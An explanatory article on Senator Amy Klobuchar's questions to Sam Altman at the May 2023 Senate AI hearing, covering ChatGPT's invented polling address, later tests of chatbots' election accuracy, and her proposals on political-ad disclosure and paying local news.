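# Amy Klobuchar's questioning of Sam Altman at the May 2023 Senate hearing on AI

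## What was the hearing, and what was Klobuchar's part in it?

On 16 May 2023 Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, questioned Sam Altman at a United States Senate hearing on artificial intelligence (AI). Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Campaigns were already preparing for the 2024 elections, and Klobuchar asked what OpenAI would do about false voting information. She also asked whether local news organisations would be paid for their content. Her turn took a few minutes of a session that lasted almost three hours.

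The hearing, "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence", took place before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), a printed transcript with the witnesses' written statements and later answers. ChatGPT had been public for about six months at the time. Altman had never testified before Congress, according to The Express Tribune's report on the hearing's announcement, and he did not do so again until May 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

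Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a short statement about personal data, disinformation and inequality in what seemed to be his own voice. He then explained that voice-cloning software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the audio, and that ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. He asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. He called the hearing the first in a series, and said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had the same choice to make about AI.

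Altman testified under oath alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had long criticised the reliability of AI systems. Senators questioned them in seven-minute rounds. Much of the discussion was about whether to create a federal agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Altman and Marcus favoured one, while Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI that existing regulators could enforce. Klobuchar, the fifth senator to ask questions, asked about two specific harms rather than the agency.

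### What ChatGPT was, and the terms the senators used

DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* (2023) described ChatGPT as a chatbot that answers questions with human-like responses. A user types a question or an instruction, and the program writes a reply, such as an essay, a song or a tweet. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer what a user writes. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model in May 2023, powered the paid version.

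Such a model builds its reply piece by piece, choosing words that plausibly follow from what came before. The result is often true, but it can also be a fabrication that reads as fluently as a true statement. Blumenthal used the common name for these fabrications, "hallucinations". Marcus told the senators about a chatbot that had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Altman accepted that the models still made mistakes. He told Blumenthal that users were fairly sophisticated about checking what they read, but he worried that they would check less as the models improved.

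A separate limitation is the training cutoff, the date when a model's training text ends. Altman told Klobuchar that the current GPT-4 had "ended training in 2021", so on its own it would have had no information about a polling place that moved in 2022. Web access can supply newer information, and OpenAI had recently released plugins, add-ons that connected ChatGPT to outside services. But a later cutoff or a search tool does not rule out fabrication, because a model can still produce a false sentence about something its training text covered well.

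The legal term that came up most often was Section 230, the US law that generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, explained that someone slandered on a billboard can sue the person who made the statement but not the company that owns the billboard. The analogy fits a chatbot badly because the company's own product composes the sentence. Marcus made the same point by distinguishing between reproducing content and generating it. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the law's protection, but Marcus said later in the hearing that nobody yet knew for certain whether it applied.

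Klobuchar said in passing that she agreed with Graham about Section 230 and that "we just can't let people make stuff up" without any consequence. Graham, whose turn came directly after hers, had not yet mentioned the law at the hearing, so she was presumably referring to a position she already knew.

### Klobuchar's offices, then and now

Klobuchar worked as a corporate lawyer before she became the chief prosecutor of Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, in 1999. She entered the Senate in 2007 and ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. Her father, Jim Klobuchar, was for many years a journalist and columnist at the Star Tribune in Minneapolis, which bears on her questions about local news. These biographical details come from MPR News' *10 things to know about Minnesota's next Governor Amy Klobuchar* (2026).

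In May 2023, Klobuchar sat on the Judiciary Committee and on Blumenthal's subcommittee. She also chaired the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration (the Rules Committee), which oversees federal elections. She cited that role when she turned to voting information, calling election misinformation part of her job. She also had experience of disputes with large technology companies. In a later statement from her office, *Klobuchar Urges Action at Senate Judiciary Hearing on Children's Safety Online*, she recalled that she and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, had both chaired the antitrust subcommittee.

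After Republicans won control of the Senate in the 2024 elections, Klobuchar became ranking member of the privacy and technology subcommittee, which had questioned Altman, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's list of assignments for the Congress that opened in January 2025. The subcommittee's new chair was Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had spoken just before Klobuchar at the 2023 hearing. Klobuchar is also the ranking member of the Agriculture Committee.

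She will soon give up all of these. On 3 November 2026, Minnesotans elected her governor, the first woman to win the office. She beat Lisa Demuth, the Republican speaker of the state House, by about 55 percent to 42, according to Skinner's *Amy Klobuchar exits Senate* (2026). She takes the oath on 4 January 2027 and must resign from the Senate (MPR News, *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota's next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?*, 2026). The governor then appoints a temporary senator, who serves until a special election in November 2027. Klobuchar may make that appointment herself, depending on when she resigns.

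### The political advertising bill

Before she asked Altman anything, Klobuchar mentioned a bill on political advertisements that she had "just introduced" with Cory Booker of New Jersey and Michael Bennet of Colorado, both Democrats. She did not name it. The three had introduced the *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (S. 1596) in the Senate on 15 May 2023, the day before the hearing. REAL stands for "Require the Exposure of AI-Led". Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, had introduced a nearly identical bill (H.R. 3044) in the House on 2 May.

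Clarke's reason, given in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Democrat introduces legislation to combat AI in political ads* (2023), was that 2024 would be the first US election cycle in which campaigns, parties and outside groups used AI-generated content in their advertising. Klobuchar similarly argued in a press release from Senator Michael Bennet's office, *Bennet, Klobuchar, Booker Push to Regulate AI-Generated Content in Political Ads* (2023), that AI could now generate images and videos for political ads and that disclosure law had to keep up.

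The bill would have amended the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971. A political advertisement with an image or video footage that generative AI had made, in whole or in part, would have had to carry a clear statement of that fact. The sponsors set out what would count as clear:

- in a text or graphic advertisement, lettering at least as large as most of the other text;
- in an audio advertisement, a spoken statement of at least three seconds at the beginning or end;
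- in a video with sound, the spoken statement plus a written one on screen for at least four seconds.

The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, would have had 120 days to write detailed rules, including a definition of AI-generated content. The requirement would have applied to advertisements from 1 January 2024. The bill would also have extended an existing category of regulated election advertising to messages that someone pays to place or promote on a large online platform.

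The bill covered only images and video, so a radio advertisement with a cloned voice like the one Blumenthal played would not have needed a label. It also would not have covered the example Klobuchar was about to give, a plain-text tweet that nobody had paid to promote. She seems to have seen this gap, since she called political advertisements only "the tip of the iceberg" and moved on to voting information.

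S. 1596 went to the Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired. LegiScan's *US SB1596* shows no later action, although Peter Welch of Vermont joined as a fourth sponsor. The entry *REAL Political Advertisements Act* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the bill as defunct.

### What Altman had already told Hawley

Hawley, the second questioner, had raised elections before Klobuchar spoke. He cited a recent paper by Chu, Andreas, Ansolabehere and Roy, *Large Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*. The paper found that a language model adapted to the news a particular group consumes could predict how people in that group would answer survey questions. He asked whether companies, campaigns or foreign governments might use such predictions to work out which messages would move voters.

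Altman called this "one of my areas of greatest concern". He was troubled by the models' more general ability to persuade and manipulate, including through disinformation in one-to-one conversation, with an election due the next year and the models improving. He said that companies could adopt policies voluntarily, that some regulation would also be wise, and that people should know when they are talking to an AI and when content might be AI-generated. His widely quoted remark "I'm nervous about it" came next, in reply to Hawley, before Klobuchar had asked anything. He compared AI to the arrival of Photoshop, when doctored images fooled people for a while until they learned to be suspicious. He thought this would be similar, "but on steroids", and would require responsible companies, regulation and public education together.

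When Klobuchar raised elections, Altman began by saying that they had "talked about this a little bit earlier", but Hawley and Klobuchar were asking about different problems. Hawley was worried about deliberate persuasion. Klobuchar was worried about wrong information on where to vote, which can keep someone from voting even if nobody meant to deceive them. Labeling a message as AI-written would not correct a wrong polling address in it.

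### The order of her turn

Blackburn had just pressed Altman about payment for musicians, with Nashville's songwriters in mind. Klobuchar opened with a joke, saying that she had asked ChatGPT for the top creative song artists of all time and that two of the top three, Prince and Bob Dylan, were from Minnesota. Blackburn said she was sure they had moved to Nashville at some point, and Blumenthal said this was one thing AI would not change.

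Klobuchar then raised the advertising bill and voting information. She said that when she and her staff asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, it invented an address. After Altman answered, she replied briefly that other platforms would have the same problem, then moved to what she called "number two", intellectual property, by which she mainly meant payment for local news. She interrupted Altman's answer twice to bring him back from national media to local reporting.

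Marcus asked to add something about news. Klobuchar, short of time, added a last question about whether researchers should have access to social media companies' data, and he addressed both together. She thanked him, and Blumenthal called on Graham.

Montgomery took no part, although she spoke about elections later. She told Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that any algorithm used in elections should come with disclosure of its data and performance. She told Welch that companies should be accountable now for AI that spreads election misinformation, whether or not Congress created an agency. When Blumenthal asked which areas needed bans or especially strict rules, she named misinformation and said that people needed to know what content AI had generated.

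Klobuchar did not speak again, though Coons mentioned her platform-data bill two turns later. Only Blumenthal, Hawley and Booker took a second round of questions before the hearing closed at 12:54 p.m. The contents pages of the Senate Judiciary Committee record also list written questions to Altman from Blumenthal, Kennedy, Thom Tillis of North Carolina and Dick Durbin, the committee's chair, but none from Klobuchar to any witness.

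## What did she ask about voting information, and did Altman answer it?

When Klobuchar asked about false voting information, Altman talked mostly about catching people who produce falsehoods in bulk. He said very little about her example, in which someone asks an ordinary question and gets an invented address.

### The tweet about Bloomington

Klobuchar said that she and her staff had "just asked" ChatGPT to write a tweet about a polling location in Bloomington, a suburb of Minneapolis. Their prompt said there were "long lines at this polling location at Atonement Lutheran Church" and ended "Where should we go?" She called the result "a completely fake thing" and quoted its instruction to "Go to 1234 Elm Street."

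Klobuchar acknowledged that no election was under way, but said the primaries were coming and she expected "all kinds of misinformation". She asked Altman what he was "planning on doing about it". She did not say which version of ChatGPT her staff had used. She also did not read out the whole tweet, so it is unclear whether it included a warning to check the address.

The prompt called for a tweet telling people that one polling place was crowded and that they should go to another, so the tweet needed an address. If the model had no list of Bloomington polling places and no way to search for one, it had no basis for giving a real address and would fill in a common-looking one. "1234 Elm Street" looks like the sample address on a form. The most charitable reading is that it was a placeholder, which a staffer might have recognised, but a voter who saw it in a published tweet would have had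 less reason to doubt it.

Live data alone would not have rescued the tweet, because the question rested on a mistake. On election day a Bloomington voter cannot simply pick a quieter polling place. Minnesota assigns voters to a precinct by home address, and each precinct has one polling place. The polls close at 8 p.m., and anyone in line by then may vote, however long it takes. (Early voting in person follows different rules.)

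A correct tweet would therefore have told people to stay in line if Atonement Lutheran was their polling place, reminded them of the 8 p.m. rule, and linked anyone unsure to the polling place finder on the Minnesota secretary of state's website. Sending voters to a real polling place nearby would also have been wrong, and arguably worse than sending them to Elm Street, because they would have left one line, joined another and learned only at the front that they could not vote there.

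### Altman's answer

Altman said that OpenAI was "quite concerned" about elections and hoped that industry and government could work together quickly. He then spent much of his answer explaining why ChatGPT is not social media, calling it a "single-player experience". He described it as a tool that helps a user write more efficiently. He said the user can change the text, test its accuracy or ask for another version, and that the text reaches other people only when it "spreads through social media or other ways".

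There is a good case for this distinction. A social network chooses which posts to show to millions of people, and it can label a false post, show it to fewer people or take it down. ChatGPT in 2023 gave a draft to one person, who read it and decided whether to publish it. Once that person had copied the text elsewhere, OpenAI could not recall it, so rules written for social networks would fit ChatGPT badly. It would make more sense for OpenAI to look for suspicious patterns in users' requests and for the networks to deal with what people post.

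But ChatGPT, unlike a word processor, supplied the address. Klobuchar's staff typed in the church and the long lines, and ChatGPT added where to go instead. People who ask where to vote usually don't know, so they are also the least able to check the answer. Altman had told Blumenthal he worried that users would check less as the models improved. When the person asking is a voter, a wrong answer can keep them from voting even if no one else sees it.

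Altman then described what OpenAI was already doing. He said there were "things that the model refuses to generate" and that the company had policies. He singled out its monitoring as important. "At scale, we can detect someone generating a lot of those tweets", he said, "even if generating one tweet is okay".

As that last remark shows, little of this applied to Klobuchar's example. Her staff had asked for one tweet, with no intention to deceive anyone, and ChatGPT had not refused. A system that looks for high volume would not have flagged the request. It would also have missed ten thousand voters who each asked once and received a different wrong address, because no single account would have stood out. Refusal was the measure that could have helped, since a chatbot that declines to name a polling place and links to the official finder cannot invent one. Altman did not say that ChatGPT would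 do this.

Altman's measures are stronger against deliberate mass production of false voting information. Someone who wants a thousand tweets sending Bloomington voters to the wrong address has to request them, and the requests leave a pattern that OpenAI can look for. Its policies allow it to close the account. Refusals probably help less, because a request for a tweet about a crowded polling place reads the same whether it comes from a volunteer or a saboteur.

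Klobuchar replied, without returning to the address, that there would be "other platforms", and that if they were all "spouting out fake election information", past Russian interference would be only the tip of the iceberg. This was a fair objection to relying on monitoring, because OpenAI can watch only its own services, and a propagandist it bans can switch to a competitor or run a freely downloadable model. But it also shifted the discussion to deliberate interference, the kind of problem Altman had addressed, when the error in her own example was not deliberate. She went on to local news before either of them had said what ChatGPT should do when a voter asks where to vote.

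### How chatbots have answered voters since

In January 2024, eight months after the hearing, more than 40 election officials and AI experts put that question to five models. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news site Proof News and a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, had convened the group. They gave each model 26 questions that voters might ask and rated the 130 answers. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) reports that most raters judged 51 percent of the answers inaccurate and 40 percent harmful.

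Seven of the questions asked where to vote in a particular zip code, and Google's Gemini got six of them wrong. For one in Phoenix, it produced a long list of outdated polling places, many of them outside the area. A voter would have found these much harder to recognize as wrong than 1234 Elm Street. OpenAI's GPT-4 declined to list polling places and gave correct links to official sources, which is what Klobuchar's staff had needed. It did worse on other questions, wrongly stating, for example, that Texas voters may wear a MAGA hat to the polls. OpenAI had pledged that month to direct voters to CanIVote.org, but none of GPT-4's answers mentioned it.

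Meta, whose Llama 2 was among the least accurate models, called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers had used a developer interface instead of Meta's consumer chatbot. Proof News accepted that consumer versions might behave differently and that the sample was small. OpenAI's spokesperson did not dispute the results and said the company would keep working to "elevate accurate voting information".

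GPT-4's good results on polling places do not prove that OpenAI had fixed Klobuchar's example, because the testers asked a question and her staff asked for a tweet. The model can answer a question by saying where to look, but it is more likely to fill in the address itself when asked to write a tweet.

In 2024, Minnesota's election office received a complaint about Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. After Joe Biden left the presidential race that July, Grok wrongly told users that ballot deadlines had passed in nine states, including Minnesota. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, and four of his counterparts wrote to Musk in August. They said that Grok had repeated the error for more than a week and that posts on X had spread it to millions of people. X then had Grok direct people with election questions to the government site Vote.gov. The episode fits Altman's account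 of how false text spreads, except that this chatbot was built into the social network.

More recent tests suggest that ChatGPT handles the polling-place question well. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries with the question "Where is my closest polling location" in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in 88.2 percent of its replies to this question, compared with 33.6 percent for other voting questions. States United explained that a chatbot cannot match a voter's address to precinct maps in real time, so the only responsible answer is to send the voter to the official lookup tool.

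The same researchers found factual errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers in autumn 2025 and none in early 2026. The improvement is probably real, but the two rounds covered different sets of questions and states. An answer could also count as accurate and still leave out something the voter needed.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a stricter test from June 2026, covering ten states, including Minnesota. The researchers, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, asked six models 15 ordinary voting questions per state, in English and Spanish. They rated 12 percent of the English answers outdated or inaccurate, and another 16 percent incomplete or unclear. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 percent of its English answers accurate and complete.

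Across all six models, 77 percent of the English answers about Minnesota were accurate and complete, compared with only 50 percent of the Spanish answers, the widest gap of any state. The models did especially badly on which documents a Minnesotan needs when applying for an absentee ballot, with seven of the twelve answers wrong or out of date. Many included the outdated rule that the voter's witness had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although any adult US citizen can be a witness since 2024. This kind of error is harder to catch than an invented address because the information was once correct and may still appear on old web pages.

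The researchers asked each question only once and chose some states because their rules had recently changed, so the error rates may be higher than a national sample would show. For Minnesota, they did not ask where to vote or what to do about a long line.

A much larger study found that errors continued into the last weeks before the midterms. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) examined 151,872 answers from seven AI products about voting and candidates in 63 closely fought races for *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes NPR's reporting on the study, gives the figures for October. That month, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could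 mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. ChatGPT was wrong or out of date about one time in ten, and Claude one time in three. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

The Washington Post ran the test closest to Klobuchar's request, because its reporters asked for a finished document. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for an address in every US county, more than 3,000 guides in all. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. A search tool can also bring in errors from other sites. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district, which it had taken from a one-man website that labels much of its content as AI-generated.

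Overall, 48 percent of the guides named no congressional district, and 22 percent of those that did named the wrong one. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the 48 percent as an error rate, but it mostly reflects omissions. ChatGPT was among the chatbots that named the wrong district least often, mainly because it usually named none, which made its guides incomplete but safer for voters.

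Estimates of how many voters use chatbots this way vary widely. Wilkins cites an October Pew Research Center survey in which 8 percent of US voters said they had used a chatbot for election information. Schaul and Duncan cite a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look it up. The wording may explain much of the gap, since "AI" can include the summaries that appear above search results. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May poll of registered voters in which 15 percent planned to seek political information from chatbots. Even the lowest figure would mean millions of people, so an error rate of a few percent matters.

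### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI's main remedy for users who ask in good faith, which Altman did not mention in 2023, is that ChatGPT now draws on voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles registration rules, deadlines and voting locations with state and local officials. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, that the service was live in the United States and that answers also link to official sources. These links give some substance to Altman's point that users can check what they read.

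It is harder to say how much such partnerships help. Schaul and Duncan concluded that the partnerships had not prevented significant errors, although the mistakes they describe concern candidates and districts more than polling places. Good data also helps only if the chatbot looks it up. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, only about a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude with more than 600 election prompts to see whether it would search the web when needed.

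To prevent deliberate misuse, OpenAI bans election interference, attempts to discourage people from voting, and deception about the source of AI-generated content. It also bans mass-produced messages for or against a candidate, even truthful ones, and accepts no political advertisements. Someone who ordered a thousand false tweets about polling places would clearly break these rules, but a campaign volunteer wouldn't break them by asking for one tweet in good faith and getting a wrong address.

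Altman's claim about monitoring has some support. Since February 2024, OpenAI has published reports on misuse of its tools, including by covert influence operations. In August 2024 it closed a group of ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write articles and social media comments, some about the US presidential election. Most of the posts it traced got few or no likes, shares or comments. By October 2024 it had reported disrupting more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, including hacking groups.

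So OpenAI can find organised abuse at least some of the time. But a list of the operations it caught can't show how many it missed, and it acknowledged that information Microsoft had published the week before helped in the Iranian case. The Iranian accounts were also producing political persuasion, whereas a batch of short tweets, each giving a wrong address, would look much more like ordinary use. OpenAI's success against propaganda is therefore only indirect evidence that it would notice such tweets.

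## What did she ask about local news, and what has happened since?

Klobuchar next argued that local papers would not survive unless technology companies paid for the news they used, and she asked Altman to respond. He said he would like to help local news but did not say whether OpenAI would pay for it. OpenAI has since signed licences with news publishers, most of them large. The bill Klobuchar was promoting never reached a full Senate vote.

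### The bargaining bill

She began with the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA), a bill that she and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had reintroduced that March. It would give news organisations an exemption from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to agree on prices or to boycott a customer together. She said the exemption would let them negotiate "with basically Google and Facebook" for better rates. A small paper can legally refuse Google its articles, but it has little bargaining power on its own, and hundreds of papers that refused together to gain more would risk prosecution.

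Jennifer Bertetto, who runs the Pennsylvania publisher Trib Total Media, had testified for the bill the year before, according to Felton's report for the company's own news site. Google paid her company $144,000 a year, about 2% of the $7 million its journalists cost, according to Competition Policy International's *Klobuchar & Kennedy Re-Introduce Journalism Antitrust Bill*.

The procedure in the U.S. Senate's *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act of 2023* (2023), the text as introduced, runs as follows:

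1. A publisher or broadcaster announces publicly that it is forming a negotiating group, and others have 60 days to apply. Two members are enough, and each has one vote whatever its size.
2. The group notifies the platform, which must reply within 30 days. The two sides then negotiate in good faith over the price and terms of "access", which means acquiring, crawling or indexing the members' content.
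3. Once it has sent the notice, the group may jointly withhold its content.
4. If 180 days pass without a deal, a group that consists only of publishers can demand final-offer arbitration. Each side submits one offer and a panel of three arbitrators picks one of the two, which discourages extreme demands.

The offers had to reflect what the news was worth to the platform, with no deduction for the readers it sent to the publishers. This matters because Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, have long argued that those readers are already a form of payment. The "little radio stations" that Klobuchar told Altman were among the worst off would have gained less than newspapers, because they could bargain together but a group that included them could not demand this arbitration.

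The exemption would have lasted six years, Johnson (2023) reported for Deadline Hollywood. It would also have overridden state antitrust laws, according to the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, *S. 1094, as reported by the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2023).

The bill would not have required OpenAI to negotiate with news outlets in 2023 because the company was far too small. It covered platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States whose owners also had either annual US sales or a market value above $550 billion, or a billion monthly users worldwide. Google and Microsoft met that test and were building their own chatbots. ChatGPT has since grown enough that it would probably qualify.

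Klobuchar cited "Australia and the like" as a precedent. Australia's News Media Bargaining Code became law in 2021 and was the model for the JCPA. It looked like a success in May 2023, because the threat of compulsory arbitration had led Google and Meta to sign deals with Australian publishers. The example has since weakened. *Is the JCPA Coming Back?*, published by Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposes the bill, reports that Meta later signalled it would not renew its Australian deals.

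Canada passed a similar law in June 2023. Meta responded by blocking news links there, and publishers lost traffic and revenue. Google, however, agreed to pay Canadian publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year. Collective bargaining seems to work only when the company needs news in its product.

### A third of newspapers gone by 2025

Klobuchar then cited "a study by Northwestern" which predicted that a third of the newspapers of two decades earlier would be gone by 2025. The projection comes from *The State of Local News 2022* (Abernathy and Franklin, 2022), a report from Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism. By 2022, the country had lost 2,500 newspapers since the baseline year of 2005 and had 6,380 left, which implies a starting total of about 8,900. Losing a third of them would mean losing just under 3,000.

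The projection was that the country would lose a third of its newspapers by the end of 2025 "if current trends continue unabated". Klobuchar left out that condition. Her wording closely matches a Washington Post column, *Every Week, Two More Newspapers Close* (Sullivan, 2022), which also left it out.

The losses came faster than the report projected. *Confronting the Future of Local News* cites Northwestern's 2024 count, which already showed more than 3,200 papers lost and fewer than 5,600 remaining. By October 2025, nearly 3,500 had been lost, according to Poynter (2025). The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), published this October, has the latest figures. About 5,400 papers remain, down 40 percent from nearly 9,000 in 2004. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 closed, or nearly three a week, compared with just over two a week when Klobuchar spoke.

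So her number was sound, and even a little low, but it is weaker as an argument about AI. Northwestern announced the projection in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it reflected the damage from lost advertising and readers. The Local News Initiative attributes the latest closures to shrinking revenue and steep rises in the price of newsprint, fuel and other materials.

AI may now be adding to the trouble. The new Northwestern report also found a 50 percent drop in traffic to local newspapers' websites, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). People who get an answer from a chatbot or a search summary have less reason to open the original article. But traffic can also fall because social networks show fewer news links or because papers publish less.

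Klobuchar also told Altman that without payment "we're going to lose any realistic content producers". That goes too far, since some 300 local outlets, most of them digital, have started in the past five years. But they have not filled the gaps, and 238 counties now have no local source of news.

### Why she did not want papers to rely on lawsuits

Klobuchar correctly noted that there was "an exemption for copyright in Section 230". The law does not affect intellectual property claims, so an online service cannot use it as a defence when a newspaper sues for copyright infringement. A newspaper that believed OpenAI had copied its articles could therefore sue in 2023, whatever Congress decided about Section 230.

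Klobuchar said that asking "little newspapers to go out and sue all the time" could not be the answer, because they would be unable to keep up. An American publisher must register a work with the US Copyright Office before suing over it, and usually has to register early to claim the fixed damages that make a small case worth bringing. This was a serious burden for a paper that updates its website all day, and the office did not offer group registration for news websites until July 2024.

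### Altman's replies

Altman said he hoped that "tools like what we're creating can help news organizations do better". He called a vibrant national media critically important and conceded that "round one of the internet" had not been good for it. Klobuchar replied that she meant local reporting, such as high school football scores and a scandal on the city council. She said local outlets needed "to be compensated for their content and not have it stolen".

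Altman said that GPT-4 was "not a good way to find recent news" because its training data ended in 2021. He doubted that it could do a great job of linking to other sites, although plugins might make that possible. He said OpenAI "would certainly like to" help local news if it could.

Altman's answer was reasonable in May 2023 as a response about competition for readers. But Klobuchar had asked about payment. An AI company can train a model on a newspaper's archive, or it can fetch today's story when a user asks about it. The training cutoff limited only the fetching. Articles from before the cutoff could still have been in the training text, and Altman did not say whether they were or whether OpenAI owed anyone for them.

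Altman had come closer to an answer a few minutes earlier, when he told Blackburn that content owners should benefit from the technology "no matter what the law is" and that OpenAI was still discussing the economic model with them. Klobuchar could have asked whether this included the owner of a weekly paper. OpenAI later told a committee of the British House of Lords that it could not train today's leading models without copyrighted material.

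### Marcus on transparency and machine-written news

Klobuchar asked Marcus about another of her bills, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which she sponsored with Coons and Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. It would have required large social media companies to give data to independent researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. She asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether this would help.

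Marcus called transparency "absolutely critical" and said scientists needed access to AI models and to information about their data. The bill, however, dealt with social media, so a newspaper could not have used it to find out whether its archive was in GPT-4's training text. The sponsors reintroduced it in June 2023, but that Congress ended without passing it.

Marcus raised another problem, which payment would not solve. He expected AI systems to produce a great deal of unreliable news, which would make life "even more competitive" for local news organisations and lower the quality of the market as a whole. He cited a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, as having found "something like 50 websites" that bots were already generating. NewsGuard had found 49, in seven languages, and published the study two weeks before the hearing.

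NewsGuard's count of such sites passed 1,200 in 2025 and 2,000 by that October. Some of the increase may come from better detection, but Marcus was clearly right that the sites would multiply. It is harder to show that they take readers or advertising from local papers, since many are content farms with no connection to a particular town. They can also do harm by introducing errors into chatbots' answers, as happened with the Burke County address.

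### Links, licences and grants

Altman's point about recent news went out of date almost immediately. OpenAI was rolling out web browsing to paying ChatGPT subscribers the week of the hearing. It switched the feature off in July 2023, after finding that it could display the full text of paywalled pages, and brought it back in September. In October 2024 it launched ChatGPT search, which answers questions about current events and links to its sources. ChatGPT can now handle the recent news that Altman said it handled badly, and whether OpenAI should pay for the news it fetches has become a much more pressing question.

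OpenAI pays some publishers. Two months after the hearing, it licensed part of the Associated Press's archive. Over the next year it signed agreements with Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that the News Corp deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

Local papers benefit from these deals mainly when they have a large owner. Hearst's agreement of October 2024 covers more than 40 newspapers, including the Houston Chronicle and the San Francisco Chronicle. The Associated Press is a cooperative of American news organisations, so its members may benefit indirectly. An independent weekly has nobody to negotiate for it and too few articles to interest OpenAI. Klobuchar's bill was meant to fix this weakness, but it would have helped only with future access, because papers cannot take back text that a company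 has already copied, even if they jointly refuse to let its crawler in.

OpenAI has also given money to local journalism, in line with Altman's hope that its tools would help. In July 2023 it announced $5 million for the American Journalism Project, which funds non-profit local newsrooms, plus up to $5 million in credits for its software. In October 2024 it joined Microsoft in funding AI projects at five metropolitan news organisations, including the Minnesota Star Tribune, through the Lenfest Institute. The grants help the newsrooms that get them, but OpenAI sets the amounts, and the money is not payment for articles. The $5 million in cash is less than Trib Total Media spent on its journalists in a year.

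### The newspapers that sued

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. On 30 April 2024 eight more newspapers sued them, including the St. Paul Pioneer Press, from Klobuchar's home state. The eight papers accused the companies of copying millions of articles to train their models and of building chatbots that sometimes repeated the papers' text. They also complained that chatbots attributed made-up claims to them. In one example, a chatbot credited The Denver Post with the idea that smoking could cure asthma.

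OpenAI's main defence is fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, let the central copyright claims go forward. His ruling did not decide whether the training was fair use.

The first two court decisions on AI training, both from 2025, do not establish that AI companies can train on news without infringing publishers' rights, although Public Knowledge argues that they do. Book authors brought both cases, one against Anthropic and one against Meta, and the judge in the Meta case wrote that he was not declaring AI training lawful in general. A newspaper can also argue, as a novelist usually cannot, that people ask chatbots for the information the paper sells.

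The Pioneer Press is not the kind of little newspaper Klobuchar had in mind. It and the other seven belong to chains controlled by Alden Global Capital, a hedge fund that can pay for years of litigation. Their suit therefore supports her view that small papers cannot rely on the courts, although a victory could set a precedent that helps small papers.

A class action could also help small papers, since one case covers many copyright owners. Anthropic settled such a case with authors over pirated books, but the settlement covered only books registered with the Copyright Office in time. A small paper that never registered its articles would probably get nothing from a similar settlement.

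### What became of the bill

After Marcus finished, Klobuchar thanked him for making the argument for "why we have to mark up this bill again in June". The Judiciary Committee had already approved a version in 2022. Congress dropped it after pushback from Google and Meta, according to Engadget's *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act*.

The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 7 at its markup on 15 June 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2023) lists four Republicans in favour: Graham, Kennedy, Chuck Grassley and Ted Cruz. Alex Padilla of California was the only Democrat to vote against it. Blackburn, who had pressed Altman on pay for songwriters, also voted no, as did Hawley.

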